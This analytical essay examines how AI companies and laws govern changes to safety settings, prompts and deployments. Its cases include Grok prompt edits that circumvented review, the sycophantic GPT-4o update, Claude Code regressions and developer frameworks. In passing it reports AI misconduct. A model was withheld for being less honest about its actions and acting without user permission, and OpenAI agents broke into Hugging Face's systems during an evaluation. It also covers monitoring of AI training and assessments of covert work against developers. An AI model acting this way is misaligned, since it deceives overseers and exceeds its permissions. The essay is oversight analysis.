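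OpenAI's rules on what could block a launch also left the testers who had doubts in a weak position. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. The company measured hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but mainly to track its progress. Its process for reviewing general behaviour was less formal than its process for reviewing the severe risks it already tracked.

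By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They edited the system prompt that night, but the full rollback took about a day, partly because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI then said it would formally treat the following as grounds for blocking a launch:

- hallucination;
- deception;
- poor reliability;
- problems with the model's personality, which would include flattery.

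OpenAI also committed to blocking a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good. This commitment matters more than the list, because the testers in April could not have said which item on it described their unease. It is also harder to apply, because testers probably find something slightly off in most new models, and OpenAI didn't say how many must object or how strongly.

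OpenAI also made more routine promises to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

### An employee got round xAI's review

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users' questions on his social network, X. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

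Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users read the prompt. He had a point, since outsiders did find the line within days of Grok 3's release, but by then it had begun to affect answers. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that reviewers reportedly missed the line before a larger update went live. Perhaps the employee consulted nobody about the line and it then went through review in a big batch, in which case xAI had a review but the reviewers didn't look closely enough.

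By April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump when The Decoder asked who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave the same cautious reply to rephrased questions. The Decoder took this as a sign that Grok had been deliberately modified, which is plausible, but its tests could not show who made the decision or whether anyone reviewed it.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of a streaming service. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of the replies. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and violated its policies, and that the person responsible,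 whom it did not name, had "circumvented" its code review process.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on each change. xAI also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The promise about employees suggests that xAI already required a review, but its systems accepted an edit that had not had one.

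Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to an update, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, to code that supplied Grok with instructions. The update unexpectedly restored a set of old instructions. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off.

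To find the cause, xAI staff removed parts of the instructions and checked how the answers changed. They blamed three instructions: not to be afraid "to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok therefore tended to produce more of it. The company apologised, deleted the old code and restructured the system.

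xAI's July update caused this problem without any edit to the prompt. If the review that xAI promised in May applied only to prompt edits, an engineer could have followed it and still released the update. Cloudflare had a similar problem in November 2025, when a change to database permissions altered the list that its bot classifier relied on.

Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history. He called the manual publishing process "clearly not adequate" and suggested that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes live. Because of the missing line, people who checked the published prompts were reading a different text from the one Grok received. This doesn't prove that xAI hid anything, because its staff may not have known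 that the old instructions were in use.

xAI's promises in May did not prevent the failure in July, and a promise made after an incident is generally weak evidence that a company has fixed the problem. On a different safeguard, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform in June 2026.

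### Meta's reviewers approved a bad rule

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white ...", according to the Taipei Times version of the story (2025).

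Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* reports that, according to the document containing the rules, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that those passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters had questioned.

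Meta's approval gate looked sound because the rules were written down, several departments had to agree to them, and one approver's job title included ethics. The six departments at Geismar also approved a hazard, but they didn't see it, whereas Meta's reviewers could have found the problem by reading the rules.

The approvers may not have read the passages. At two minutes a page, 200 pages take nearly seven hours, and a busy lawyer might reasonably have concentrated on the parts with legal consequences. Each department could then have checked its own concerns, such as whether a rule was lawful or whether contractors could apply it consistently, and left somebody else to judge whether it was right. Or the approvers may have read the passages and accepted them. Reuters' findings don't show which happened, and the remedies differ. Shorter documents would help reviewers who hadn't read the rule,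 but not those who had read it and thought it acceptable.

Stone's explanation also reflects badly on the reviewers. If the passages contradicted Meta's existing policies, someone who compared the two documents should have noticed before several departments signed off.

### Did Microsoft's test in India need approval?

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. According to Microsoft, a model that reaches capability thresholds chosen by the two companies needs a review before its first release or before another product uses it. Microsoft says that they applied this process to GPT-4, but there is a dispute about whether Microsoft had already given a version of GPT-4 to users of its search engine, Bing, in India.

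The question first came up in February 2023, when the new Bing chatbot told a New York Times journalist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the misbehaving chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". In March, Microsoft confirmed that the preview of the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, according to Fortune (2023). Even if both statements are true, they don't show which model people in India were using in late 2022.

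In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said some employees thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that Microsoft denied it.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on accounts from people close to OpenAI's board of directors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly failed to tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. In the winter of 2022 he also told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

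The New Yorker returned to the subject in April 2026, in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about it informally after a board meeting. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

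Madhyamam reports that Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially told the New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but that the company later confirmed they had. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker's investigation, but it may have come earlier.

If Microsoft did confirm the test, the remaining question is whether it needed the board's approval. Under the wording Microsoft later published, a trial with members of the public looks like a first release. But a product team could see a limited experiment as preparation for a release, and many companies treat small tests as part of the evidence for a later review. The distinction made no difference to the people in India who used the chatbot. A company therefore needs to decide in advance whether a test on real users counts as deployment and, if so, how many users it takes.

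### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The best-documented recent case concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models. Users complained for about six weeks that its work had got worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a changed default, a software bug and a new line in the system prompt; the model weights did not change.

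On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message to users, who soon complained. It then made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed its decision. Anthropic had correctly predicted a small loss of quality from its tests, but it had misjudged how much users would mind.

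A change made on 26 March to save money introduced the bug. When a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later step, so Claude lost its record of why it had made earlier decisions and began to repeat itself. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it. But the bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

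Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code from other parts of the system, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a reviewer, human or AI, needs to see the code that a change interacts with as well as the change itself. But the test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about, so it doesn't show how well automated review works in general.

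On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and normally to 100 words in its final answer. The company had tested the prompt internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran had shown a decline. After the complaints, staff ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

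Small drops like this are easy to miss. Suppose the old prompt solves 80% of tasks and the new one 77%, and a developer tries each on 500 different tasks. About one time in eight, the new prompt will by luck score at least as well as the old one. Long prompts add to the difficulty. Platformer describes Drew Breunig's review of a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude, which found many "hotfixes", text that seemed to correct problems found after release. Someone approving one more line can't easily predict how it will interact with all the others. Anthropic says its length limit did damage in combination with other prompt changes.

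Overlapping changes also delayed the diagnosis. The lower default and the bug were both live from 26 March to 7 April, and each affected a different group of users. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make these changes easier to review and audit. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable. More staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

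All three changes made the tool less useful, which gave paying customers a reason to complain. If a new line in a prompt instead made a model 3% more likely to help with a dangerous request, the people who benefited would not report it.

### Which failures could a better committee have stopped?

| Change | Time until someone noticed | Repair | Most promising safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About three days from the start of the rollout | Prompt edit the same night, then a rollback of about a day | A committee that can refuse on testers' judgement |
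| Grok prompt, February 2025 | Days at most after Grok 3's release | Removed once users complained | Software that rejects unreviewed edits, and a closer look at large updates |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | Hours | Replies stopped within hours | Software that rejects unreviewed edits |
| Grok code, July 2025 | By the next morning | Chatbot switched off after 16 hours | An automatic check of the full instructions the model receives |
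| Meta's content standards | No figure; Reuters raised it in August 2025 | Some passages removed | A better committee |
| GPT-4 in Bing in India | Months before wider publicity | None reported | A clear definition of deployment, and a lock that both companies control |
| Claude Code default, March 2026 | Soon after release | Reversed after 34 days | A trial with some users first |
| Claude Code bug, March 2026 | More than a week to confirm the cause | Fixed after 15 days | Tests of sessions that had been idle |
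| Claude Code prompt, April 2026 | Within four days | Removed after four days | Broader evaluations |

The last column is a judgement, and hindsight makes some of it look easier than it was. Meta's is the clearest case for a better committee. A child protection specialist with the power to refuse would very probably have rejected the passages about children if asked to decide on them separately. Technical enforcement would not have helped, because Meta had approved the rules, and a system that releases only approved rules would have released them.

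A better committee might also have stopped the GPT-4o update, but this is less certain. Its members would have seen the same good results and vague doubts as OpenAI's staff, and without a rule for weighing the doubts, they could easily have made the same decision. A committee could have helped most by asking why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, which it had been discussing for a while.

In May 2025, a prompt change at xAI never went through the reviewers, so better reviewers would not have stopped it. The remedy is a release system that blocks any prompt without a recorded approval. Such a system offers little protection against someone who can override it or approve their own changes, and xAI has not said how senior the person behind the May change was.

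The Bing test needed both a clearer rule and a technical lock. OpenAI reportedly objected and Microsoft ran the test anyway, so a clearer rule alone might only have made the breach more obvious. If the release had required a separate authorisation from each company, Microsoft would have had to persuade OpenAI or deliberately bypass the lock.

Automated tests look more promising than another review meeting for catching problems like the July failure at xAI and the bug in Claude Code. Several people had already reviewed Anthropic's code, and another reviewer would probably have looked at the same lines. A program could have resumed an idle session, continued it for ten steps and checked whether the earlier reasoning was still there. At xAI, a program could have compared the complete instructions Grok received with the text reviewers had approved, and stopped the update if they differed.

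## Which changes do AI developers and the law now require to be reviewed first?

Software could have blocked the unreviewed edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, but somebody first has to decide which edits need approval. Six large developers have published frameworks that set out when they will review a model for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

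The table compares editions from 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and the other companies may have revised theirs.

| Company and 2025 edition | What triggers review | Who advises and decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly pose a severe risk that existing safeguards don't address | The Safety Advisory Group advises; the chief executive or a delegate decides |
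| Anthropic, May | A model notably more capable than the last one the company fully tested | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| Google DeepMind, September | A model that reaches a "critical capability level", before general release | A company governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate |
| Microsoft, February | Early tests that suggest a dangerous capability | Staff make a recommendation; executive officers or their delegates decide |
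| Meta, February | A frontier model that might enable a catastrophic attack | Reviewers from several disciplines advise; a leadership team decides |
| xAI, August | Scores on safety tests, such as how often the model answers restricted questions | "Risk owners" are responsible for reducing each risk |

Most of these triggers concern what a model can do. Loosening a filter leaves the model's abilities unchanged, so it might not trigger a review. xAI's test could reveal a weakened filter, but only if staff ran it again after the change. Companies may also have rules for such edits outside these frameworks, such as Anthropic's promise to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

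### Which later changes does OpenAI's framework cover?

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless a Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report lists how severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each possibility and the evidence that they work.

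Changing a model that people already use can require a new review. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant features, if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. An update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable also counts. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether OpenAI's framework applies.

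The general wording could cover system prompts and classifier thresholds, although they are not among the examples. Suppose a Safeguards Report relies on a biology classifier that catches 98% of dangerous requests in tests, and an engineer raises the threshold so that it catches only 90%. The report no longer describes the safeguards in use, so the change arguably needs a review. But the framework doesn't specify how large a drop would require one, and an engineer who sees the edit as routine tuning may never ask the advisory group.

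Many harmful changes fall below the framework's definition of severe harm. The flattering version of GPT-4o probably did, and so would a rule like Meta's, which let chatbots flirt with children. OpenAI handles persuasion, for instance, through its usage policies and its Model Spec instead. The Model Spec is a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

The framework's security requirements contain the closest thing to an approval gate for settings. For models with High capability, the lower of the framework's two danger levels, OpenAI requires a formal process for authorising, documenting, testing and approving all changes to systems, applications and infrastructure before deployment. Changes to critical infrastructure need approval from more than one person. Staff must also keep records and be able to roll changes back.

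The phrase "all modifications" to systems would literally include a new system prompt. But the requirement appears in a list of measures against intruders and disloyal staff, so engineers may apply it mainly to servers and passwords. Even if they apply it to prompts, an approval might show only that the engineer had permission to make the edit, not that the edit was safe.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a lower bar for harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. For each model the framework covers, the company records why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. If one of those conditions were "the biology classifier catches less than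 95% of test requests", the record could also trigger a review of threshold changes.

### Who can refuse a change at OpenAI?

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group examines safeguards, it can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited deployment. It can't refuse a deployment. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, and they can make decisions without the group's participation.

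OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, the committee gained the power to delay a release over safety concerns, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. But the committee can't act on a change it doesn't know about, and a new prompt could reach every user before the committee next meets.

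The board also had a veto under the framework's first version, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). That version gave each model a risk score and allowed deployment only if the score was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. Under the 2025 edition, deployment depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This standard is more flexible, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether OpenAI has broken it.

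OpenAI's directors have some legal protection from commercial pressure. When the company restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important one requires directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. A director who wants to stop a release therefore has grounds to disregard what the delay would cost.

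In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes acted without asking the user's permission. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, praises the company for publicly refusing to release it. Refusing was relatively easy because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. It could be harder to refuse to loosen a filter that paying customers complain about every day.

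In its post of 18 November 2026 on managing frontier risk, OpenAI says it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, or from internal to external deployment. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the Preparedness Framework the group reviews every deployment the framework covers. These statements can both be true if some models advance without falling under the framework, but "may" leaves it unclear which reviews the group takes part in. Loosening a safeguard on a public model wouldn't trigger this review, because the model is already at the last stage, external deployment.

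Who prepares the evidence is also disputed. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*), but the newspaper did not withdraw its report.

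According to both accounts, senior staff now lead the work on separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Specialists may well understand their own subjects better this way, but there is a risk that nobody examines how the subjects interact. For example, a model with strong hacking skills could disable the monitoring that a biology safeguard depends on. Jain or someone on her staff could examine these interactions if they have the time, but we can't tell from the reporting line alone whether anyone does.

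### Has OpenAI rewritten its framework?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The next month, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It appears not to have released a new version by the end of November. The safety posts it listed from 7 October to 9 November don't include one, and the post of 18 November describes new procedures without presenting a new framework.

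The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, the higher danger level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It still relied on the April 2025 edition of the framework. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

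The 2025 edition also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company described safeguards for Astra in its posts, so it may have met this requirement without rewriting the framework. Since August, OpenAI has also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol models. When the monitoring system raises an alert about a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

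A rule published in a post is much better than no rule. But to find out what OpenAI now requires, readers have to combine the 2025 framework with several later posts and work out which one applies. If a rule appears only in a post, OpenAI could also drop it without going through the framework's amendment procedure.

### Who approves a change to the rules?

A company can bypass a review gate by changing the rule that created it. If every prompt edit needs three signatures but one manager can reduce the number to one, that manager controls the gate. Amending a framework can therefore be a loosening change that affects every later decision.

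OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to amend the Preparedness Framework, and the company's leaders decide, as they do for deployments. The leaders can therefore rewrite the framework that constrains their own decisions, although the board could reverse their changes. The company's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI presents material changes to the board's safety committee and the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but doesn't need their approval. It publishes these changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

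The 2025 edition allows OpenAI to weaken safeguards without amending the framework. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

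Suppose OpenAI's biology filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 80%. OpenAI could consider lowering its own rate to 85%. The argument for this is that a determined attacker would use the rival's model anyway, while scientists using OpenAI's would get fewer wrongful refusals. But some attackers may have access to only one of the models, and those with access to both would have a second weak filter to try. The clause also lets OpenAI judge the overall risk itself, although it has a commercial interest in the answer. If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standards of all the others.

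Anthropic's 2025 policy had a stronger amendment procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. Even so, version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

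One argument for removing the pledge is that a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one. The argument against it is that the pledge mattered most when it was hard to keep, and a company has the most to lose by pausing in a close race. Anthropic could still slow down without the pledge. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks in 2026 and said that the decision was unrelated to any security incident. But a company can choose not to repeat a voluntary delay without breaking any promise.

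Changing the written rules doesn't immediately change the model. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. It acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully follow the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A committee that approved the document would therefore still need to test whether each model followed it.

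The revision also shows how hard it can be to classify a change. One Model Spec principle says that a model should control the side effects of its actions and tell people about them. OpenAI moved this principle from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi calls this a demotion and regrets it, but cites an Anthropic model's response that the move made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new text also gives clearer guidance on what users have authorised. The revision could therefore be read as loosening the principle, tightening it or doing some of each. OpenAI publishes a log of changes to the document, so outsiders can see and debate them.

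### What can outside assessors check?

OpenAI has used outside testers for years. In November 2025 it wrote that it supported their publishing their findings after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

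OpenAI then planned assessments that could last weeks or months and cover safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents of misalignment, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

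- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a broader test of its monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. They plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
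- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, such as unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. This access could reveal problems that OpenAI's own tests missed. But the assessors can't see Slack, where staff presumably have many of their discussions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and chooses which employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of this criticism.

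Apollo and Transluce also face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which is a useful protection because it lets readers know that something is missing. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

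Short visits also limit what assessors can find. Researchers from METR and another organisation spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones reports that they had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. Four months should allow more careful work.

Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the new terms fell short of Altman's pledge and made it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had asked colleagues why outside assessors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised. OpenAI says that assessors need deep access but that it also has to protect security and confidential information. It describes these agreements as a first phase.

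None of the four assessments directly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. To test the company's change control, an assessor could request the approval records for the last 100 changes to safety settings and look for changes that had none. The second Transluce assessment might come closest, because OpenAI intends to share information on how evaluation results affect its decisions to release models. The published terms don't give any assessor the power to stop a release or a change.

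The assessments also help OpenAI keep a promise to the US government, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and the government can't enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). An auditor appointed under the accord could ask who approved a change to a safety setting, but the company doesn't need the auditor's permission to make it.

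### What does the law require before a change?

Some of the laws below require developers to review certain changes themselves before release, and most of the rest require them to publish or report information. None generally requires developers to get a regulator's approval before loosening a safety setting on a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude.

The EU AI Act has the strictest rule on changes, which applies to "high-risk" systems, including many AI tools for hiring, education and credit scoring. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended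 purpose.

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants removes the software's check for bias against older people. If the company had not planned this change in the first assessment, and the change means the system no longer meets the law's requirements, the company would have to fix the problem and assess the system again before supplying the new version. For most high-risk systems, the provider does this assessment itself, so the company usually approves its own change. An outside body has to take part only in certain cases, such as for some systems that identify people from their faces.

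The Act also has a version of the pre-approved envelope for systems that continue to learn after release. The provider can use the first assessment to describe future changes and their effects on performance, and those changes then don't count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that for most systems no regulator examines the plan in advance.

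These rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, and these duties began to apply in August 2025. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must assess the severe risks of its most capable models and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will update a model's report if, for example, further training has materially changed what the model can do, or if the way people use the model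 or the way OpenAI has built it into its products has materially increased the risk.

The code comes closest to requiring a review before a safeguard is loosened. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report must finish the update and the risk assessment behind it before releasing the change. A large cut in a biology filter's coverage could well require such an update. But the developer decides whether the change is important enough, and could argue that the filter is separate from the model. The AI Office receives the report but doesn't have to approve it before release. A small change to a prompt would probably not require an update.

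California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require developers to have a committee approve every change that loosens a safeguard, but a developer whose framework promises this could be penalized for skipping the approval.

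The company can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A developer could abolish its committee on 1 March, loosen a filter the next day and publish the change to the framework on 31 March. Regulators and customers might not find out until the looser filter had been in use for four weeks. A promise that appears only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is probably harder to enforce under SB 53, because OpenAI has named a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under that law.

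New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the developer would still have judged the risk first. The final version follows California's approach more closely and requires large developers to publish their safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

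Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in May 2026, would add third-party audits to requirements that CIO Dive reported were much like those of California and Colorado. An auditor could find that a company had loosened a filter without following its own procedure, which a published framework or incident report might not reveal. But audits usually look at past decisions, so they would do more to deter such changes than to prevent them.

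In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and supported California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards for the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. InfoCom reports that companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this or what role governments would play. It would add a check when a model became more capable, but a company can loosen a safeguard at any time, even if the model's capability has not changed.

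## How could a review gate for AI safety settings work?

A review gate for safety settings has to cover changes to those settings, not only new models. Other industries already use most of the parts described here, but combining them to govern AI safety settings is a proposal, as are the specific deadlines, majorities and limits.

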